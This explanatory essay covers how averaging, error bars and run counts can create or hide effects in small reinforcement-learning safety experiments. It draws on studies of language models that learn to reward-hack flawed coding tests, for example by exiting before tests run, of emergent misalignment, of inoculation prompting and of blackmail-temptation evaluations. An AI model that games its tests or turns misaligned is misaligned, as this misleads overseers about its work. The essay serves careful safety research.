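# How Aggregation Choices Create or Hide Effects in Small-Sample Reinforcement Learning Safety Experiments

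## What lies between a training run and a bar in a figure?

AI safety researchers often train a language model several times with reinforcement learning, measure how often each trained model misbehaves, and plot the average as one bar in a figure. A second bar shows the average for the same training with a safeguard added, and readers compare the two. To produce each bar, researchers choose which numbers to keep and how to combine them. When each bar summarizes only three to five training runs, those choices can determine whether the bars differ.

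### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns the switching pattern that earns points. For a language model, the prompt replaces the room temperature, the written answer is the action, and the whole answer usually gets a single reward. The training program samples several answers to one prompt and compares their rewards. In one common version, an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. Suppose one of four answers to a coding problem passes the tests and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The passing answer has an advantage of 1, and each of the others has an advantage of −1/3.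 The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing answer more probable and the others less probable.

That arithmetic does not reflect how the answer passed. Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. To provoke this behavior, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about exploits such as ending the program before any test runs.

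The same arithmetic makes results cluster at the extremes. If none of the sampled answers contains a hack and all of them fail, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Once all of them hack, the rewards are equal again and, as Jose and Stastny point out, learning stops. Their hacking runs ended at a hack rate of about 100%, while some other runs never learned to hack. Early luck in sampling plausibly helps determine whether a run learns to hack. A break-out run is one in which the unwanted behaviour takes hold while other runs in its group stay near zero.

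Safety researchers care about hacking partly because of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

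Inoculation prompting is a proposed way to make unwanted behaviour generalise less by telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable there. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on a harmless case by training a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in the same month, in a paper with the same main title. A typical safety experiment compares hacking or misalignment rates with and without such an intervention.

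### From a condition down to a score

The data from such an experiment are nested, each level inside the one above. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether training a model beforehand on synthetic documents, which present reward hacking as acceptable, would work as well as an inoculation prompt. (It did not.)

| Level | What it is | In Jose and Stastny's experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | One of the training set-ups under comparison | For example, reward-hacking training with or without an inoculation prompt |
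| Run | One complete training, from starting weights to final checkpoint | 5 per condition, or 4 where the model had first read the synthetic documents |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights | The last one, normally after 24 training steps |
| Evaluation prompt | A situation put to the checkpoint | 101 scenarios from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and two scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail or to frame a colleague |
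| Transcript | One recorded response or episode | 100 for each of the two temptation scenarios, plus the audit conversations |
| Score | A grade for a transcript | Ratings by a judge model on 8 dimensions of misconduct, or a flag for misaligned behaviour |

With one conversation per audit scenario, a run yields 301 transcripts and a five-run condition yields 1,505, all summarized in one bar. Jose and Stastny first compute a combined score for each run by averaging its eight audit ratings and two temptation rates, which gives the audit 80% of the weight. If the blackmail rate rose from 0 to 50%, the combined score would rise by 0.05, compared with about 0.17 if the three evaluations counted equally. Their weighting is defensible because the audit dimensions track different kinds of misconduct.

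*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to an individual rat in a maze, and a training algorithm with its settings to a subspecies of rat. Watching one rat run the maze a thousand times teaches us a great deal about that rat. Claims about an intervention are about the algorithm and its settings, the subspecies in this analogy, so a thousand transcripts from one run cannot stand in for a thousand runs.

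### Why a run is not a seed

Researchers often write "five seeds" when they mean five runs. A seed is the number that starts the random number generators of a run. It fixes what the program draws at random, such as the order of the training data, the starting values of newly added weights and the sampling of words. (Petri's scenarios also go by the name "seeds", which is an unrelated use.)

Runs with the same seed can still differ because the seed does not fix the arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training split long sums into parts, and some of their routines add those parts in an order that changes from one launch to the next, as *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular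 Optimization* (2026) explains. Results can also vary with hardware. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows different learning curves from the same deterministic program on two machines. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from He and Thinking Machines Lab that even if every GPU routine is repeatable, a model's answer can still depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch.

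In reinforcement learning these small differences can grow, because the model generates its own training data. *AgriManager* (2026), a benchmark for farm management, describes how a different GPU or driver can flip the choice between two nearly tied words, after which the episode diverges. During training, one flipped word can change a reward, then an update, then every later answer.

It is less clear how much of the spread between runs comes from the nondeterminism that remains under a fixed seed. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly and found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds, against 0.027 with different ones. That is 74% of the standard deviation, or about 55% of the variance. In the molecular-optimisation study, by contrast, seed-driven variation dominated in every comparison the team inspected.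 Neither study trained a language model on exploitable tasks, so I would not apply either result to safety experiments. Repeating a run under one fixed seed can produce different models, but it leaves out the variation that comes from the random draws, so estimating the full spread requires new seeds as well as new runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes a run from a fixed seed.

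### Which scores reach the bar

Researchers have to decide which runs to include. In their training curves, Jose and Stastny average misalignment separately over runs that learned to hack and runs that did not. That suits the question of what hacking does to a model, but estimating how misaligned a training recipe leaves models on average requires every run, including those that never learned to hack. Companies select runs differently. Lambert advises running several seeds on the best settings, because a developer benefits from a lucky outlier. This is sensible for a product, but if researchers keep only the best run when comparing conditions, their results reflect luck as well as the method.

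The next decision is which checkpoint to score. Agarwal and colleagues compared two game-playing algorithms, DER and CURL, on a set of Atari games. CURL had looked better in the published numbers, but its score came from a protocol similar to taking the maximum over evaluations, whereas others reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result. Taking the maximum over noisy checkpoints favors scores that are high by chance, and this upward bias grows with the number of checkpoints. *AgriManager* avoids it by scoring only the final checkpoint.

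A fallback rule then handles missing or unusable scores. In *AgriManager*, runs that a training filter stops early get the score of the step where they stopped. Betley and colleagues use a judge model to check each answer for coherence and discard the incoherent ones. Suppose 100 answers include 20 incoherent ones and 16 coherent, misaligned ones. Dropping the incoherent answers gives a misalignment rate of 16 out of 80, or 20%; counting them as harmless gives 16%. If an intervention makes a model less coherent, the fallback alone can change the height of its bar.

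### Averages and error bars

The last two decisions are which aggregate sets the height of the bar and what the error bar measures. In an invented example, five runs of one condition have misalignment rates of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 38%, and the last is a break-out run.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs: 10%.
- The median is the middle value once the runs stand in order: 3%.
- The standard deviation describes how widely individual runs scatter around the mean: 15.7 percentage points here. More runs make it more accurate but do not shrink it towards zero.
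- The standard error estimates how much the mean itself would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs: 15.7/√5, or 7.0 points.
- A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. The textbook 95% version for five runs is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, here −9.5% to 29.5%.
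- A bootstrap redraws five runs from the five, with repeats allowed, thousands of times, and looks at how the mean moves. The middle 95% of those means runs from about 2.6 to 24%.
- A permutation test shuffles the condition labels among the runs and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If 3 of 126 possible shuffles manage it, the p-value is 3/126, or 0.024.

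The textbook interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate, because the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data. One high run and four low ones are far from bell-shaped. The bootstrap drops that assumption but can only resample the five observed runs, and about a third of the resamples omit the 38% run.

Jose and Stastny provide a real example of a permutation test. Their four document-trained hacking runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and their five ordinary hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, and the actual split is the most extreme because the two groups' scores do not overlap. That gives p = 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest value this test can produce with groups of four and five.

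A bar drawn at the mean of the five invented runs has a height of 10%, which none of the runs scored. The median is 3%, and would be the same if the break-out run had scored 100%. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, also removes the break-out run. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for summarising many games at once, where a few extreme scores can dominate the average. Patterson and colleagues object to using it on the runs of a single algorithm, because it can discard rare catastrophic failures. I think this objection is even stronger in safety work, because the rare failure is often what the experiment was designed to find.

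An error bar could show a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, which for these five runs would be 15.7, 7.0 or 19.5 points. It could also describe variation among evaluation scores or variation between training runs. The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main figure come from resampling evaluation scores pooled across runs. Their appendix redraws the figure with the run as the unit, and they warn that the pooled version can understate variation between runs. In a more extreme case, *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports training each configuration only once, so its intervals cover the evaluated outputs and do not measure variation between trainings. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between repeated trainings was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

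### Creating and hiding an effect

An aggregation choice can create or hide an effect even when researchers act in good faith. It creates one when the figure shows a difference between two conditions that would be absent or much smaller over a great many runs. It hides one when the conditions do differ but look alike in the figure.

A second invented condition, this one with an intervention, gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4%. The mean is 10% in the first condition and 3% in the second, so a bar chart of means shows misalignment falling by 70%. The medians are both 3%. Which chart misleads depends on how often runs in each condition break out in the long run, which neither chart shows. If one run in five breaks out in both conditions, the intervention does nothing, but about 22% of such experiments would still show break-outs only in the untreated group, and the chart of means would show an effect that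 doesn't exist. If the intervention does prevent break-outs, the chart of medians hides a real effect. Five runs per condition are too few to tell which of these is true.

No choice of average can repair faults in the experiment itself. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) re-examines a method for preventing reward hacking and reports no hacking in some of its runs. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and the paper cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A judge model that mistakes sarcasm for malice is another fault of this kind.

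As a rough test, a problem lies in the aggregation if someone could fix it by recomputing from the saved scores, and in the experiment if the fix requires new transcripts or new training. Having too few runs is a problem of both kinds, because recomputing cannot supply the missing runs but can replace an error bar that hides how few there were.

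## How much do results change when the same training is repeated?

Repeating a training run with a new seed can change a score by a tenth of a percentage point, or it can change whether the model learns a behaviour. The most thorough measurements come from simulated robots and video games, where researchers can do dozens of runs. For language models, most of the evidence comes from three to ten runs of each of a few training recipes. These recipes vary so much in stability that no single figure for run-to-run noise can be assumed to apply to a new experiment.

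### Simulated robots and video games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, which plot the agent's score during training. The two averages were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the scatter within each group, gave p = 0.0016.

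That p-value needs care because it comes from a test averaged over the whole learning curve, not one applied to the final scores. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published figure shows only one of them. The experiment therefore shows that two groups of five runs can differ convincingly even when the training is the same, but it does not measure how often this happens.

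In the same paper, an algorithm called PPO had a mean score of 3,043 on HalfCheetah, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165, or about 37% of the mean on either side. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO's interval was only about 5% on either side. With another algorithm, DDPG, the interval was wider on Hopper (about 54%) than on HalfCheetah (29%). These intervals are rough because they come from few runs, but they suggest that the noise level depends on the combination of algorithm and task.

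Agarwal and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark on which an agent gets two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Each run trained a separate agent for every game, so the study needed 13,000 agents. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. By repeatedly drawing small sets of runs from their 100, they could see which results a paper with so few runs might have reported by chance.

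Results on Atari 100k are usually summarized by averaging each game's scores over the runs, then taking the median over games. (The earlier example of five misalignment rates used a median over runs instead.) Published medians were well above or below what the algorithms achieve on average, and one published ranking of two algorithms may have been the wrong way round. The intervals suggested that closer to 50 to 100 runs are needed, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Medians from few runs are also biased.

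The researchers also compared two separate sets of runs of the same algorithm, SPR. Even with 100 runs in each set, the two medians could differ by 20%. When the researchers artificially raised one set of scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably. For a 10% rise, they needed 100. They needed fewer runs when they used the interquartile mean instead of the median. The figure of 50 to 100 runs therefore applies to the median, a noisy statistic, on one noisy benchmark, and a safety experiment could need more or fewer.

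Patterson and colleagues repeated an experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for simulated robots, using 30 runs instead of the original five. The additional runs shrink the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 and make rare outcomes more likely to appear. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises from 41% with five runs to 96% with 30.

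### Twenty runs of safe reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward while keeping a separate cost, such as a penalty for touching hazards, below a limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated robot tasks that run fast enough on a GPU to make repeated training practical. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that an older benchmark would have taken nearly a year. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and tracked how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added runs.

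Tomilin and colleagues expressed half the width of the interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged this percentage over the algorithms and over both reward and cost. The average fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. They conclude that further runs add little on most tasks, and they used ten for their main results.

Part of the steep early fall would appear in any experiment. The textbook interval is wider when the spread is estimated from few runs, and this extra width shrinks quickly as runs are added. If the true spread between runs stays the same, half the interval is about 9 standard deviations wide with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with 20. Going from five runs to 20 should therefore still cut the width by more than half.

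With ten runs, the intervals had narrowed to about 5% on two navigation tasks, Point Goal and Point Circle, but stayed at around 30% on three other tasks, including one in which a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Each such failure raises the estimated spread, which offsets some of the benefit of more runs.

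On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The next 17 runs gave different results, and the interval was wider with all 20 runs than with three. A researcher who stopped at three would have had no warning, because the error bar was computed from those same three runs. In safety experiments with three runs per condition, a small error bar can therefore mean that the training is stable or just that no unusual run has turned up yet.

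### Scoring the same language model again

Some of the variation in language-model results comes from evaluation rather than training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models trained by others the same mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these were repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

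The scores still varied a lot on small tests. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper end looks too high for a standard deviation, because the score of a model that answers 30 questions independently cannot have one above 9.1 points, and the paper's results table has none above 9 for AIME'24. The 15 points may be a range between the best and worst scores. Either way, the noise is large enough to hide many published improvements. One small model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while its standard deviation on a 500-question test was 0.3 points.

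Hardware mattered as well. Another small model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

Several gains from reinforcement learning disappeared when the models were rescored under uniform conditions. The three Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10 to 15% on several tests. In the new evaluation, they scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept a clear advantage at 37.0%.

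Sampling more answers per question would reduce this kind of noise and takes little compute compared with training, but it would not show how a second training run would turn out.

### Training the same language model again

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained models to reason in Greek through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than reinforcement learning. After spending weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes, the team ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The accuracy scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between recipes that the team had been trying to explain.

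The low run did especially badly on logic questions, scoring 35.6% compared with 56.2% and 54.0% for the others, and it left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek. Because the same runs can vary widely on one measure and not at all on another, a safety team cannot assume that a steady accuracy score implies a steady misalignment rate, or the reverse.

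Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. The standard deviation here was 4.4 points, but its textbook 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 28 points.

Other training recipes have been far more repeatable. *More* (2026), which trains reasoning models to adapt their effort to the problem, reports results for two seven-billion-parameter models, each trained with three seeds. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.04 and 0.17 percentage points. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, 0.17 points is about two questions.

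*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studies a method in which a model learns from its own answers, with itself as the teacher. The researchers trained five models with three seeds each, and all 15 runs ended up worse than the starting model. The standard deviation of the average score across seeds was at most 0.9 points for every model. The original finding had come from a single seed per model, so the repeated runs strengthened it. Small spreads in five models are also much better evidence of stability than a small spread in one.

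The best counter-example from reinforcement learning on agents is OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that publishes open training data. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs in which an eight-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming tasks. The runs' average scores differed by at most 1.6 points on the benchmarks used during development and 2.0 points on the others. The measured gain from reinforcement learning on the development benchmarks was about 5 points, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain it.

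This comparison is limited because the three runs were only near-replicates. One used a different learning rate, and the team exported the models at different steps, including one after only ten. The differences in settings should, if anything, increase the spread, but exporting a model early could reduce it because the model has had less time to drift from the shared starting point.

Averaging over benchmarks also hid larger differences on individual benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the three models scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. Some of this spread is evaluation noise, since scoring the same checkpoint twice gave differences of up to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and about 11 points on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

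More importantly, the runs were stable in a period before training broke down. In the main run, average reward peaked at about 0.51 and later collapsed to about 0.13, as the agent spent so long thinking that it ran out of time. Raoof and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the collapse, so their 2-point figure describes only how repeatable training was up to then. They did not test whether other runs would collapse at the same point, or at all.

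### Where does the variation come from?

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to split the variation into its sources. They used a 35-billion-parameter agent that looks at screenshots of websites and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The agent made specific mistakes, such as continuing to click after placing an order, and they trained it to correct each one. It learned some corrections purely by imitation and others by imitation combined with reward. They then measured how often it took the right action on screens from new attempts.

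For each of three mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training data, trained with eight seeds on each batch, and scored the resulting models more than once. They used a statistical model to divide the variation among the batch, the seed, the screens used for scoring, the repeated scoring, and a remainder. The percentages below are shares of the variance, calculated from their published standard deviations.

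| | Stop after placing an order | Click the right form field | Click a search filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 79% | 72% | 29% |
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Screens used for scoring | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Scoring the same model again | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Remaining differences between runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |

Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed matters little and that data and nondeterminism matter more. In their grid, however, a "seed effect" means only that a given seed does well or badly with all three batches. There is little reason to expect that, because the same seed will put different data in a different order and lead to different samples. If a seed does well with one batch and badly with another, the difference goes into the remainder, together with any nondeterminism from hardware. There was apparently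 only one training run for each pairing of batch and seed, so the design cannot separate the two. The remainder was large, and when the team retrained one unchanged configuration for the search filter, the success rate went from 5% to 86%.

The finding about data is more useful for experimental design, although three batches give only a rough estimate. In many experiments, every run trains on the same examples, so researchers can't learn from new seeds how much the result depends on those examples. Sahu and Pandey checked this on the search-filter task. When they drew subsets from a single batch instead of collecting new batches, the measured standard deviation halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on these subsets had a success rate below 10%, compared with three of the ten runs on fresh data. Researchers who want to make a claim about a kind of training data, such as insecure code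 in general, need to vary the data as well as the seed.

The search filter also produced something close to break-out runs. In one set of five runs, the success rates were 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76%. In a set of ten, the runs appeared to fall into two clusters, one near 9% and the other near 80%. A test for more than one cluster gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test covered only one task. An earlier draft of the paper concluded from results of 0 out of 14 that training could not correct this mistake at all, but Sahu and Pandey withdrew that claim once they had more runs.

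### What makes a result stable?

None of these studies varied the features of a task one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Still, in the unstable cases, a run could fail outright. The robots sometimes never learned to walk properly, one Greek model lost much of its ability to follow the answer format, and some agents never learned to click the filter. In the stable cases, every run made roughly the same gradual change to a skill the model already had.

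The starting point probably matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the model sometimes takes. Before training, Sahu and Pandey's agent chose the correct filter button in only 1.4% of samples, so early luck could plausibly decide the outcome. A different agent with seven billion parameters learned the same click reliably. Raoof and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to solve some programming tasks through imitation. When they applied reinforcement learning to the model without imitation training, its average score rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%.

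Results can still be stable when a behaviour is rare at the start of training. Sahu and Pandey's agent was initially even less likely to stop after placing an order than to click the filter, yet it learned to stop in 97% of cases, with little variation across five runs. It learned this through imitation, which shows the model the right action directly. Reward alone did not teach it to stop, because it never tried stopping. Sahu and Pandey suggest that stopping was easy to learn because it is always the same short command, whereas a click needs precise coordinates.

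Averaging also makes results look more stable. A score over 500 questions varies less between training runs than one over 30, and an average over several benchmarks varies less than any one of them. This helps when the average is what matters. But if the concern is one specific behaviour, such as blackmail, a broad average can stay the same while that behaviour changes a great deal.

Reward-hacking experiments look more like the unstable cases. In the one by Jose and Stastny, for example, some runs never learned to hack. So a researcher planning such an experiment should not rely on the 2-point figure from Raoof and colleagues, even if the model and algorithm are similar.

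### Do frontier models vary less?

We cannot tell from these studies how much results would change if a leading company repeated its training, because its runs are vastly larger. The largest language models in the studies have about 36 billion parameters and use only around four billion for each word. The main run of Raoof and colleagues took 46 hours on 24 GPUs and updated the model 48 times. Repeating a leading company's run ten times to measure the noise would be extremely expensive.

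Results from frontier training could vary more or less between repeated runs than results from simulated robots. Larger batches average over more sampled answers at each update, which should reduce the influence of early luck, and training on many kinds of tasks makes it less likely that one exploit decides the result. But longer training gives small differences more time to grow, and a large model may discover exploits that a small one never tries, so we can't assume that frontier training is stable just because it is large.

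The studies also mostly measured ability, through game scores, mathematics, programming and correct clicks. Safety researchers often measure behaviour that is close to zero in most runs and high in a few. Two measures can behave very differently in the same runs, as they did in the Greek models, so researchers could learn little about the noise in a frontier model's rate of deception from even a very precise estimate of the noise in its mathematics score.

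Variation between seeds matters when a company credits a training method with a model's good behaviour and plans to use the method again. It may not be the main concern when the company is deciding whether to release a particular model, because it can test that model directly and its users will never use the models that other seeds would have produced.

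## What counts as one observation: a transcript or a training run?

Three training runs with 100 transcripts each produce 300 scores. A researcher studying the training method has three observations, one per run, while a researcher studying one of the finished models has 100. An error bar computed from all 300 scores shows the uncertainty in the average for these three particular models, but readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the method.

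### Pseudo-replication

Pseudo-replication means treating related measurements as independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation in which a million data packets come from one run. The packets are a single experimental unit observed a million times, so formulas that assume independence give confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

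*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing to which researchers can independently assign a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest thing they measure. In a comparison of training methods, researchers assign a method to each run and measure transcripts. All the transcripts from a run are affected by the same chance events early in training, so they resemble each other more than transcripts from different runs do.

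Biologists have often made this mistake. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, a design much like treating a run and measuring its transcripts. Only 22% had replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudo-replication, and the rest gave too little information to tell. Machine learning probably has the same problem, since an extra transcript costs almost nothing and an extra run can cost a great deal. Some papers count correctly. *PAVE* (2026), which trains robot controllers, reports a sample size of three for an experiment with three training seeds and 100 trials per seed.

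### How much transcripts can help

Suppose a condition has R runs and n transcripts from each. Every run has an underlying rate of misbehaviour, the rate it would show over endless transcripts. Let B be the variance of these underlying rates between runs, and W the average variance of the scores within a run. If the runs are independent,

variance of the condition's mean = B/R + W/(R × n)

and the standard error is the square root of this. Averaging over n transcripts divides W by n because high and low scores partly cancel. It does nothing to B, because a run that learned the bad behaviour pushes all of its transcripts in the same direction. Only more runs can shrink B/R.

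In an example with three runs of 100 transcripts each, a misaligned transcript scores 1 and any other scores 0. The mean rate is 0.30 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.25, so rates of 5, 30 and 55% would be typical. Pooling all 300 transcripts gives a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/300), or about 0.026. The correct calculation uses the variance between runs, B, and the variance within runs, W. B is 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, so W is 0.21 − 0.0625, or 0.1475. The standard error is then √(0.0625/3 + 0.1475/300), or about 0.146, which is 5.5 times the pooled figure.

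| Runs | Transcripts per run | Pooled standard error | Correct standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.026 | 0.104 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Collecting a hundred times as many transcripts from the same number of runs barely improves the estimate, while doubling the runs and halving the transcripts from each improves it a lot. The pooled formula is correct only in the last row, where each transcript comes from a different run. The 300 transcripts from three runs provide about as much information about the training method as one transcript from each of ten runs.

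Pooling can easily create an effect where none exists. Suppose two conditions like this one are truly identical, and a researcher calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 pooled standard errors. If the condition means are roughly normally distributed, the researcher will find a significant difference about 70% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 transcripts per run, the rate would be about 97%.

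Pooling understates the standard error more when the runs differ more. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.02 instead of 0.25, the correct standard error with 100 transcripts per run would be 0.029, close to the pooled estimate of 0.026. But researchers can only find out how much their runs differ by scoring several of them separately.

*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, gives a real example of what pooling would hide. In the first run of a method based on majority voting, the model learned to solve 20 problems it had previously failed and lost 11 it had previously solved. In the other two runs, it gained 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24, so it got worse overall. The team rescored the first run on the same 175 problems as the others to check that the choice of problems did not explain the difference. They then reported the spread over the three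 runs and declined to compute a pooled p-value.

### When the evaluation is the noisier part

Extra transcripts do help when W/(R × n) is large compared with B/R. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the sources of noise separately by training small agents to find a red ball on a grid. The experiment had 60 runs, 30 for each of two kinds of network, and replayed every saved model three more times on the same maps.

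About ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point gap between the networks in success rate at the end of training. Reveron-Fonseca also looked at a yes-or-no measure of whether a run had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive evaluations above a threshold. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this measure, and detecting a 10-point gap in it would take about a hundred pairs. Safety researchers who use a cut-off to label each run "aligned" or "misaligned" could have the same problem, and for them more transcripts per run would be worth collecting.

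Reveron-Fonseca's version of the formula also has a term for the maps, which correspond to evaluation prompts. Some maps are harder for every agent. The added difficulty cancels when researchers compare two conditions on the same maps, but it adds uncertainty to any claim about performance on new maps.

### "Shallow Beliefs", counted both ways

Jose and Stastny analyze the same data both pooled and by run. They tried document training because inoculation prompts require the developer to control the training prompts, and they wanted protection that would survive later training outside the developer's control.

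They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and patch flaws in their tests. They trained their Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The training worked, judging by the model's answers to questions. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view in debate, and approved of its own hacks.

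Jose and Stastny then ran reinforcement learning on the flawed coding tests, starting some runs from the ordinary model and others from the document-trained one. They used three setups for each starting model: the exploitable tests alone, the same tests with an inoculation prompt, and a repaired environment that the model could not exploit.

Ordinary models that learned to hack became more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, they scored about the same as models that never learned to hack, although another team found no such benefit in its own models. The document-trained hackers were the most misaligned, scoring worse than the ordinary hackers on all ten components of the combined score. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment, even though the documents described hacking as acceptable.

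The pooled error bars in the main figure have the same weakness as the 0.026 in the worked example. The analysis in Appendix B of the paper instead counts each run once, with four or five runs per condition. It gives the p-value of 0.008 for document-trained hackers against ordinary hackers, and the same value against inoculation-prompted hackers.

The document training had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, mainly on the test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, so the comparison also had to be checked without that test. The two p-values are then 0.016 and 0.024, so the main comparison still holds when the unit of observation changes.

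The four document-trained runs appear to share one document-trained starting model. If so, Jose and Stastny repeated the reinforcement learning four times but applied the main document training only once. The permutation test is good evidence that this starting model produces more misaligned hackers than the ordinary one. To learn whether document training usually has this effect, researchers would need to repeat that stage too, preferably with newly generated documents.

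### Why clustering by question is not enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses a similar problem with test questions. Some tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related scores within each group, or cluster, of questions.

The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the mean and adds a term for clustering. To get this term, it multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for every pair of scores in the same cluster, sums the products, and divides by the square of the number of questions. When scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Each cluster counts as one observation if its scores always agree, while the result is the ordinary standard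 error if they are unrelated.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only about 10%.

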